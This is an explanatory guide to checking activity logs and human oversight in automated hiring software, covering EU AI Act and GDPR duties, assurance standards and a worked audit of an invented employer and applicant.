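# Checking that activity logs and human oversight work in automated hiring systems

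## How automated hiring works and what the two safeguards are for

An automated hiring system is software that scores, ranks, filters or rejects job applicants, using fixed rules, a trained model or an AI agent. Employers usually get it from a vendor. They use it mostly early in recruitment, before anyone has met the applicant, and for jobs that attract many applicants. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has looked at how employers do this, and its *Key findings* include the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Reading them all at three minutes each would take one person 500 hours.

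In December 2025 SHRM, the US professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 27% reported AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR work, and 60% of extra-large organisations had AI somewhere in HR. In the UK, *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026), from the equivalent body, CIPD, described the adoption of many recruitment technologies as still "fairly limited". SHRM's recruiting figure covers only AI, but many employers also reject applicants using simple rules that don't count as AI, so the share with some form of automatic rejection is probably higher.

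Employers have two safeguards to keep this process accountable. An activity log is a time-stamped record of what the system received, what it produced, and what people did with that output. Human oversight means a person can understand, question, change or stop the system's output before it takes effect. In hiring, that person is the reviewer, a recruiter or hiring manager who checks the system's output about applicants.

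### One application, from form to rejection

Leila, an invented applicant, applies for a graduate post on a Monday evening. The system scores 400 applications for the post, and the employer can interview 40 people.

| Stage | What happens | What the log should record | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Leila submits her answers and CV at 21:04 | Time, job, answers and file as received | Staff can ask for a missing or unreadable file |
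| Knock-out questions | She confirms her right to work and passes | The rule, its version, her answer, the result | Staff can correct a bad rule and reinstate those it rejected |
| Scoring | The system gives her 63 out of 100; the pass mark is 60 | Score, model version, criteria, weights, pass mark | A reviewer can set the score aside and assess the CV afresh |
| Ranking | She comes 212th of 400 | Her position, the length of the list, the time | A reviewer can read out of order |
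| Dashboard | A reviewer sees the list, best scores first | Who opened which application, when, and what the screen displayed | The reviewer can disagree with the score |
| Status change | On Wednesday at 10:15 the reviewer selects everyone below 40th place and rejects them together | Who or what acted, singly or in bulk, the old and new status, the reason | The reviewer or a colleague can reverse the change |
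| Message | The rejection email goes out on Friday | Template, scheduled time, time sent, any cancellation | Until Friday, staff can stop the email and restore the application |

A knock-out question can be as simple as asking about the right to work, but employers can also write looser rules. Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications*, a help page for one recruiting product, explains how to reject anyone whose answer contains or merely resembles a given piece of text. In its example, a rule built on "localization" also matches the word "local". The software applies the conditions in order and stops at the first match, so the stored reason for a rejection may not be the only one that applied. The ICO does not regard the result of a yes-or-no filter as a "decision" in data protection law, because the software only enforces a static rule, even though an applicant who ticks the wrong box is still rejected.

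A single product can also reject applicants in several ways. Kula's *Knockout questions* lists three: knock-out rules, an AI score, and a fraud detector. An assessor (the person who checks the safeguards) could ask for "the automatic rejections", receive the records for only one of these, and never learn about the others.

The next stage produces a fit score, which is a number, grade or colour that rates an applicant's suitability. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that software calculates the score from material such as written applications and skills tests, using weights that the recruiter sets for features such as adaptability. Workday's *HiredScore Grades*, for example, describes a scale from A to D based on how well a CV matches the job description. Applicants who send no CV, or send one in an unsupported format, get no grade, so an employer that sorts its list by grade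 should know where those applicants appear.

Scoring methods change as well. Workday's *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), a release note, introduced an optional version of the same product in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, checks each required qualification against the CV. Once a customer switches over fully, jobs opened from the chosen date use the new method and older jobs keep the old one. A customer can later go back and have applications re-graded. Two people with identical CVs could therefore get grades from different algorithms in the same week, and one person could get two grades for the same application. A log entry that records only "grade C" would be of little use in explaining either case.

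Ranking determines which applications a reviewer reads first and, when time is short, which ones they read at all, though it rejects nobody by itself. Workday warns in its guidance that people with grades C or D might still suit the job very well. Its example is an engineering post that asks for a master's degree and ten years of experience, where the best candidate has a bachelor's degree and eight more relevant years. A reviewer who reads only the applications graded A or B would miss that candidate. In one case from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, managers interview the top scorers and manually reject the rest without considering every application. The ICO treats those rejections as automated even though a person entered them.

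A log can mislead most easily when it records a status change. Workday's *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* lists a function for advancing or rejecting candidates individually or in bulk. Leila's reviewer rejected 360 people with one action. If the log records each rejection on a separate line under the reviewer's name and doesn't mark it as part of a bulk action, it will look like 360 human decisions. Ashby's product at least attributes its automatic rejections to "Ashby Bot", which separates them from a recruiter's actions.

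The rejection email comes next, often after a deliberate delay. In the SmartRecruiters product, according to SAP's *Creating Rejection Screening Questions*, an employer can send it one hour, two days or five days after the application. The system marks the applicant as rejected immediately but delays both the email and the update to the applicant's portal. Workday's *Add Notification Delays to Recruiting Business Processes* says a delay can keep a rejection from arriving the moment someone applies. The delay is mainly for appearances, but it also gives a person a last chance to intervene. Ashby's users can view, change or delete a scheduled email, but to reverse the rejection, someone must also restore the application.

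### Why the log and the reviewer depend on each other

The log lets someone reconstruct a decision. In the UK, the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that they can ask how an automated decision was made, contest it and request a review by a person. The reviewer, perhaps months later, needs the CV as the system received it, the score, the version of the system that produced it and the pass mark at the time.

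Oversight lets someone change the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight matters most while the system is running, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding an output, suspending the system and disregarding its output as forms of intervention. Leila's reviewer would override the system by moving her to interview despite her rank. If a knock-out rule were faulty, suspending the system would be the right response, because the rule may be rejecting dozens of people an hour.

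The degree of human oversight varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Over-the-loop oversight can handle large volumes but detects harm to individuals late, and it needs a record of actions rather than predictions. A manager could not tell from a monthly chart of average scores whether anybody had opened Leila's CV.

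A person with the power to intervene may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and the EU AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Expertise protects against it only partly. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and accuracy fell significantly among both novices and experts when the suggestions were wrong. This experiment was in medicine, and recruiters have much vaguer standards for what counts as a right answer.

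Each safeguard is weak alone. Without a log, a reviewer who confirms everything without reading it (rubber-stamping) can describe their work just as a conscientious reviewer would, and nobody can show whether the description is true. If the log works but the oversight doesn't, the employer has an accurate, timestamped record of its mistakes but no reviewer who reliably catches them.

Even with both safeguards in place, the log doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewer missed. Suppose a system recommends 500 rejections and the reviewer correctly overrides five. The log would look the same whether the system made five mistakes and the reviewer caught them all, or it made 50 and the reviewer missed 45. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about safety-critical engineering, where a record that someone accepted the work does not establish that the work is correct.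 Someone has to find out independently how many of the 500 recommendations were wrong. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling the decision logs, including both positive and negative outcomes, and inserting deliberate anomalies to see whether operators notice. In hiring, the second method means using a seeded case, which is a test application with a known right answer.

### What an assurance review is

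An assurance review gathers evidence on whether a safeguard meets stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The form comes from accountancy. In *The five elements*, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, identifies three parties to an assurance engagement: the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the people who will use the report. For a hiring system, these might be the head of recruitment, the assessor and the board.

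An assessment depends heavily on its criteria. An assessor can check line by line whether a named reviewer opens each application and records a reason before a score-based rejection takes effect. A criterion such as "recruiters exercise appropriate oversight" is hard to test, because two assessors could look at the same facts and disagree. Some criteria come from laws and regulations, and the parties write others for the assessment.

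Internal auditors, an outside firm or a regulator can do the review. Internal auditors know the systems but belong to the organisation they examine. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for auditors of US listed companies, addresses this problem in *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing controls over financial reporting. An outside auditor may use the work of internal staff to the extent that they are competent and objective, but should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. By that standard, the recruitment team should not assess its own reviewers. A regulator can also publish findings without doing such a review. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that its findings came from voluntary engagement, not from an audit or investigation.

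The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) recommends bias audits and performance tests, which examine a system's inputs and results rather than its logs or human oversight. A tool could therefore pass both even if the employer's log omitted half the rejections.

*AS 2201* also distinguishes between design and operating effectiveness. A safeguard's design is effective if the safeguard would achieve its purpose when competent people with the necessary authority follow it as written. It operates effectively if such people did follow it over the period under review. Suppose an employer requires a reviewer to check every score-based rejection before the email goes out. The email leaves one hour after the application, but reviewers open their queue each morning. Even if everyone followed instructions, the rejection of Leila's Monday-evening application would go out before anyone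 arrived at work, which is a design failure. The employer then repairs the design by extending the delay to two days. Over the next three months, the log shows that reviewers never opened a third of the rejected applications. This is an operating failure, which rewriting the rule would not have revealed.

Under the PCAOB's standard, an assessor needs less evidence to conclude that a safeguard failed than that it worked. A safeguard can also be effective under the standard despite an occasional lapse.

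The evidence itself comes in different strengths. The PCAOB ranks the auditor's methods from weakest to strongest as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control, and holds that inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Adapted to hiring, for the claim that reviewers read every application before rejecting it, the order runs roughly like this:

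1. **A policy** shows what the employer intended. It is a document, but it existed before anyone had followed it, so it belongs below the records that a working safeguard leaves behind.
2. **An interview** with a reviewer can bring out shortcuts that no policy mentions. It also depends on memory, and on the reviewer's willingness to admit to skipping the low scorers.
3. **A screenshot** can prove that an override button existed, or that one application received a written reason. The employer usually chooses which screen to capture and when.
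4. **System records** cover the whole period. From them an assessor can count the rejected applications that nobody opened and measure the time between opening and rejection. They are only as good as their completeness, and an export that the assessor watched or ran is worth more than a spreadsheet that arrived by email.
5. **A test the assessor runs** comes closest to direct proof. The assessor submits a strong application that the system is likely to score badly, then checks whether the reviewer rescues it and whether the log captured each step.

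System records can show that a reviewer opened an application but not that they read it, which is the main reason to also run a live test with an invented applicant. Under the EDPS checklist, such tests must not adversely affect operators' performance or have an impact on individuals. In hiring, the assessor therefore has to withdraw the invented applicant before it takes an interview place from a real one.

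## The EU AI Act: what must be recorded and what a reviewer must be able to do

Many of the criteria for assessing employers in the EU come from the AI Act, the 2024 law that AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces in plain text. Some of the Act's duties fall on vendors, which it calls providers, and others on employers, which it calls deployers. Its rules on logs and human oversight cover only "high-risk" AI systems, and the EU has postponed them for hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Until then, an assessor can measure an employer against these rules but can't report a breach of them.

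### Which hiring tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 4 covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. It also covers systems for decisions about promotion and dismissal. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

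The Act covers a hiring tool only if it is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A knock-out question about the right to work is therefore probably outside the Act, even if it rejects more people than the scoring does. An assessor who reviews only what the Act covers would miss those rejections.

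Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that do appear in Annex III. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision, and it must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications
- improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
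- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating CVs

A system that profiles people can't use any of these exceptions. The law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work. Software that gives Leila 63 out of 100 for suitability is very likely profiling her.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that aren't. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and took comments until 23 June, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even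 when a person makes the final choice, so a vendor can't escape the rules just by calling its scores recommendations. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that the exceptions don't apply to complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions. That would make it harder for a vendor to split a scoring tool into small components and claim an exception for each.

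The Commission's guidelines aren't binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach. An assessor should check for a final version before relying on an example from the draft.

A vendor that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it sells the product, and must still register the system in an EU database. The assessor should ask for the documented reasoning. The Act gives only the authorities a right to see it, so an employer that wants a copy should require one in its contract.

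### What the log must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the vendor's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the employer's monitoring of the system in operation. The article does not prescribe detailed log fields for hiring systems, although people often claim it does.

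Article 12(3) sets detailed logging requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act contains no equivalent list for hiring, and Article 12 does not mention the fields that would explain Leila's rejection, such as her score or the pass mark.

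An assessor could argue that some of those fields are necessary because Article 12(2) asks for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and an employer can hardly monitor a scoring tool without the scores. A vendor could reply that monthly averages are enough for monitoring. Article 12(2) doesn't settle this, and its three purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person it affected. But Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions, including hiring decisions that significantly affect them, so an employer has a good reason to log more than Article 12 requires.

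The Act's logging duties concern events in the high-risk AI system. If one vendor's software scores an applicant and a recruiter rejects the applicant in another vendor's database, the first vendor's log may end at the score. The assessor would then need both logs and a way to match the applicant across them.

Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of employers. Both apply only to logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Employers often use hiring software as an online service, so the vendor may hold the logs, and an employer that has never tried to download them may not know whether it can.

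Employers must keep logs for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't say what is appropriate for hiring. An applicant rejected in January who complains in August could find that the employer deleted the evidence in July. If the employer deletes entries at six months, an assessor testing whether a safeguard operated effectively over a year will be missing half of the evidence.

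### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In Leila's case, a reviewer could disregard the score by assessing her CV without it, or reverse the output by restoring her application after the rejection.

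Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. A safe state is easier to picture for a machine than for recruitment software. If a reviewer stops the scoring on Wednesday but the rejection emails scheduled for Friday still go out, stopping the system hasn't prevented the harm. A sensible reading would require the stop procedure to hold those emails too, though the Act doesn't spell this out.

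None of this requires a person to make every hiring decision. Article 14 doesn't prohibit an AI system from making a final hiring decision without a qualified human involved, although The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) reported that this won't be allowed. The closest provision is Article 14(5), which covers only remote biometric identification and generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

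The table restates the duties as yes-or-no questions for an assessor. The questions are more specific than the law because the law often sets no measurable standard.

| Provision | Question | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) | Does the system record events without anyone entering them by hand? | Which events count |
| Article 12(2) | Can the employer use the log to see how the system treated a particular group of applications? | How much detail monitoring needs |
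| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Can the vendor or employer produce an entry from six months ago? | When a longer period is appropriate |
| Article 14(4)(a) | Can each reviewer name the system's main known limitations? | How much understanding is enough |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Do the vendor's materials warn reviewers about automation bias? | Whether the warning has to work |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Can each reviewer explain what a given score means? | How accurate the explanation must be |
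| Article 14(4)(d) | Can a reviewer send a low-scoring applicant to interview? | How quickly, and with how many approvals |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Does the stop procedure halt pending rejections? | What a safe state is in hiring |
| Article 26(2), competence and training | Did each reviewer pass a test on this system before handling real applications? | The content, length and standard of training |
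| Article 26(2), authority | Does the written procedure allow a reviewer to override a score? | Whether a manager may discourage overrides |
| Article 26(2), support | Does the schedule leave enough time to read the applications? | The number of applications per reviewer |

The last question is probably the most revealing. At three minutes each, the 400 applications for Leila's post would take 20 hours to read. If the employer allots one reviewer a single morning, it hasn't provided the support the job needs, however much training it has recorded. The Act sets no maximum workload, so the assessor has to choose a reading time and justify it.

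Most of these questions test design. An employer could answer yes to all of them while its reviewers confirmed every score unread.

### Who checks the vendor

Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, which means the vendor does the assessment itself, without an outside auditor. Under Annex VI, the vendor checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

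The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by an outside body. According to recital 125 of the original Act, a limited role for professional certifiers seemed appropriate at first because they had experience with product safety but little with risks of this sort. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools later.

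A CE mark on a hiring tool therefore records the vendor's own conclusion that the tool complies. The mark still has some value, because a vendor that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can demand its documentation and logs. But authorities usually investigate after something has gone wrong. The mark also covers only the product. A vendor can truthfully declare that its software has an override button without knowing that a customer has told recruiters never to press it.

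For an assessor, the declaration is therefore a starting point. The most useful vendor document is the instructions for use, which every employer must receive. They must set out the human oversight measures and, where relevant, describe how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The assessor can follow these instructions on the employer's installation and check whether the records appear as described.

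Some employers will have to do the vendor's work themselves, because Article 25 makes a company the provider if it repurposes a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, for a high-risk use. A recruitment team that sets up a chatbot to rank CVs could therefore have to carry out the conformity assessment too. The 2026 amendments require the original supplier to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

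### The unfinished technical standards

Technical standards should eventually fill some of the gaps in the table. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Vendors don't have to use them, but if a vendor follows one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

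Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards for the AI Act. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced emergency measures, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts, to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

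By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had been published. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, it is EN 18286, which covers the vendor's quality management. An assessor can't use it to decide which events a hiring log should contain.

CEN-CENELEC circulated the European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), for comment in May 2026. The draft isn't specific to any sector. Its clauses cover choosing which events to log, protecting the log and helping the deployer monitor the system. The more specific headings, on reference databases and the people who review results, are again for remote biometric identification. A hiring vendor that follows the draft will still have to decide for itself most of the fields to log.

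The draft European standard relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. In June 2026 neither was finished, though the international standard had reached its final draft. VDE, the German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard in *EU AI Act* (2025). That draft calls for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, including interventions by users. An assessor of hiring systems needs the records of human oversight most. The draft also calls for time stamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs, but it doesn't impose a fixed format.

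Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Judging by its table of contents, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), the German standards body's English version of the draft, goes further than the Act in several places. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and has clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias. The clause on reaction time could give an assessor grounds to criticise a system that sends a rejection email before any reviewer starts work. However, the headings on reviewers' independence and competence are in the part about remote biometric identification. The German comment period ran until 7 October 2026, so finishing the standard by the end of the year looks difficult.

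How the standards are made is in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards will in practice determine much of what "effective" oversight means, so it matters who can see and influence the drafts.

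### The postponement to December 2027

The EU formally adopted the postponement through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council approved in final form on 29 June 2026. The law is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that publication came at the last minute. The Brussels Times article, from late August, still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of employers' duties.

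All the articles on classification, logs and oversight discussed above will now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

The amended Article 111(2) has received less attention than the delay but could matter more. Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. An employer could therefore apparently start using an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 without taking on the high-risk duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

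When a vendor updates its software every few weeks, it isn't obvious what counts as a significant change. Replacing a scoring algorithm with a large language model seems to count, while changing a button's colour doesn't. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the vendor planned the change in its initial conformity assessment. An older product may never have had one. After December 2027, an assessor should therefore first establish the product's release date and history of changes.

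The legislators justify the delay by arguing that vendors and employers lacked the means to comply. In recitals 2 and 40, they cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and say that keeping the 2026 date risked raising costs significantly. A vendor that rushed to build a logging system might have had to rebuild it when the standard arrived, and countries might have interpreted the same vague duty differently.

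This argument is stronger for vendors than for employers. An employer doesn't need a European standard to train its reviewers, give them authority to override a score or keep six months of logs. The EU could have postponed the design requirements and left those duties in place. Instead, applicants have to wait for both, and vendors have a reason to get products onto the market before the deadline.

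Critics have concentrated on other parts of the Omnibus. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that it moved machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails, with no record to help the driver find out why, and argue that standards can't create protections that legislation doesn't guarantee. Hiring tools remain under the high-risk rules, so the objection only partly applies to them. But the point about missing records applies equally to an applicant who wants to know why an employer rejected her in 2026.

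### Data protection law already applies

The postponement doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's own preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can at least demand human intervention, put their own view and contest the decision. (The UK, Colorado and California have tests of their own.)

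Since the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment in December 2023 (case C-634/21), it has been much riskier for employers to rely on a recruiter clicking "reject" to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a debt and passed it to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

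The court disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the person could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

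The judgment was about credit, so applying it to fit scores is an inference. At least one difference is that employers often set the weights and can explain them, which may make the gap in protection smaller in hiring. Still, the court read "decision" broadly, and a fit score that almost entirely determines who gets an interview looks much like a credit score that does the same for loans.

The court didn't say what percentage would count as "draws strongly", but an assessor can measure how closely outcomes follow the scores. If 1,000 applicants fall below the pass mark and the employer rejects 996, reviewers may have deferred to the system, or the scores may have been right. But if the log shows that reviewers opened only 30 of the 996 rejected applications, the employer will have difficulty showing that anything other than the score decided the other 966.

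## A worked review of the activity log at one employer

Northmere is an invented supermarket company, and so are its figures. Over eight weeks it received 12,000 applications for graduate and trainee posts, one of them Leila's. It rejected 9,000 people at screening and sent the other 3,000 on to a further test or an interview. A vendor's software scores each application and proposes a status, and three reviewers are supposed to confirm or change that status before the applicant gets an email. The board hires an outside assessor to find out whether it can trust the activity log for those eight weeks. The assessor needs separate tests to check whether the reviewers did their job, and those tests depend on the log.

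### Setting the criteria

A widely used standard for this kind of work is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote for subjects other than past financial information. It requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The assessor and the board agree on five:

1. Every application has a log entry for each stage it reached.
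2. Each entry agrees with the original form, file or message and with other records of the same event.
3. Someone who wasn't there can explain any rejection from the log alone.
4. Nobody can change or remove an entry without leaving a trace.
5. Northmere can retrieve any entry for as long as its retention policy promises, and only people who need the log can open it.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts financial auditing to AI in much this way. In its "criterion audit", an independent auditor checks a system against public criteria that are specific enough for an unambiguous opinion on each. The auditor either runs the tests (direct assessment) or checks the evidence the organisation submits from its own tests (indirect verification), for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.

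They built their own procedures on indirect verification, which is more efficient, and they argue that auditors who run the tests may be too involved to judge them objectively. They also concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. That protection probably matters more for a log, because an employer that has lost 240 entries can still submit genuine evidence about the other 11,760. Northmere's assessor therefore runs most of the tests herself, and a colleague who took no part in them checks her work.

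Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for a business that sells such audits. They also warn of "opinion shopping", in which clients look for the auditor most likely to pass them. If the board and the assessor set the criteria in writing before the tests start, the criteria will at least be harder to soften once the results are in.

### What a useful entry contains

The fields in the table are spread across several systems at Northmere. The web server has the form, the vendor's service has the score, and the applicant database has the reviewers' actions.

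| Field | Question it answers | An entry that fails to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant identifier | Whose application is this? | A name that two applicants share |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | A date alone, or a time without a time zone |
| Input version | What exactly did the software read? | "CV.pdf", when the applicant later uploaded another file with that name |
| Model and settings version | Which model, criteria and weights produced the score? | The name of a settings profile that recruiters can edit |
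| Output | What did the system produce? | "Fail", without the score |
| Threshold | What score did the applicant need that day? | Today's pass mark |
| Reviewer | Who acted? | A shared account called "HR team" |
| Action | What did that person or program do, and to how many applications at once? | "Status: rejected" |
| Reason | Why did they do it? | The first choice in a drop-down list |
| Message sent | What did the applicant hear, and when? | "Email: yes" |

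The log can record the input version as a hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Any edit to the file changes the hash, so the assessor can check whether the CV on record is the one the software scored.

### Tracing one application

Before counting anything, the assessor follows one application, Leila's, from the web server to the rejection email to learn how the records fit together. At each handover, she compares the records.

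The web server received Leila's form at 21:04, but the vendor's log records the scoring at 20:04, an hour before she applied. The vendor's server uses UTC and Northmere's uses local summer time. The difference is harmless once somebody knows about it, but if nobody corrected for it, a later test of whether reviewers opened applications before rejecting them would give meaningless results.

The recorded reason, "below pass mark", is also wrong, because Leila scored 63 and the pass mark was 60. Her reviewer had selected the 360 people ranked below 40th place and accepted the first reason on the list for all of them. Leila came 212th, so everyone from 41st to 212th scored at least 63, and the reason is false for at least 172 people. If Leila asked why Northmere rejected her, a member of staff who checked the log could unknowingly give her a false reason.

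When two pieces of evidence conflict, the IAASB standard requires the assessor to work out what further tests would resolve the matter. Here she needs only to compare the reason with the score and pass mark in every rejection that followed scoring. She finds 1,310 people whom Northmere rejected as "below pass mark" although their scores were at or above it.

She also traces one applicant who received a knock-out rejection, one who advanced and one who withdrew, since each takes a different route through the systems. She cannot determine from these traces how common a fault is.

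### Reconciling the counts

To find out whether entries are missing, the assessor needs a count that doesn't come from the log. She has three.

| Record | Who keeps it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Forms received | Northmere's web server | 12,000 |
| Knock-out rejections | Northmere's applicant database | 200 |
| Scoring calls on the invoice | The vendor's accounts department | 11,800 |
| Scoring entries in the log | The vendor's scoring service | 11,760 |

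The log has 240 fewer entries than there are forms. She also matches the records by applicant identifier, because ten missing entries and ten duplicates would leave the total unchanged.

Of the 240 applicants without a scoring entry, 200 had failed a knock-out question, so Northmere never sent their applications for scoring. The first criterion still requires an entry for the knock-out stage, but the database holds only "rejected" and a date for each applicant, without the rule or the answer that triggered the rejection.

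The other 40 applied on the evening of a closing date, when the vendor's service was overloaded. Northmere's system called the service, got no reply and left their scores blank. The system advanced anyone with a score of 60 or more and rejected everyone else, including applicants with blank scores. The reviewers' queue contained only scored applications, so nobody saw these 40 before the rejection emails went out. The mail server's records show that all 40 people received one.

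About a quarter of the scored applicants advanced. If the 40 unscored applicants were typical, roughly ten of them lost a place at the next stage because a server was busy. Northmere should repair the log and also score all 40 applications now.

The failure rate is low, at 40 out of 12,000, or a third of one percent. But the IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, and the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of failures as well as their frequency. All 40 failures had the same cause, and all went against the applicant. Unless Northmere changes the rule, the failure will recur the next time the service is slow.

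### Sampling in both directions

Software can match 12,000 identifiers in seconds, but a person has to make some comparisons case by case, so the assessor uses samples for those. She draws them at random from the whole eight weeks because problems may cluster around closing dates or software updates.

She picks web forms and looks for the matching log entries to test whether the log is complete. She also picks log entries and looks for the form, file or sign-in record behind them to test whether the entries are true.

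She needs both because a sample from the log can never contain a missing entry. She could read all 11,760 scoring entries and learn nothing about the 40 failed calls. The PCAOB likewise says that an auditor can't find items omitted from an account by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, its standard suggests starting from the shipping documents.

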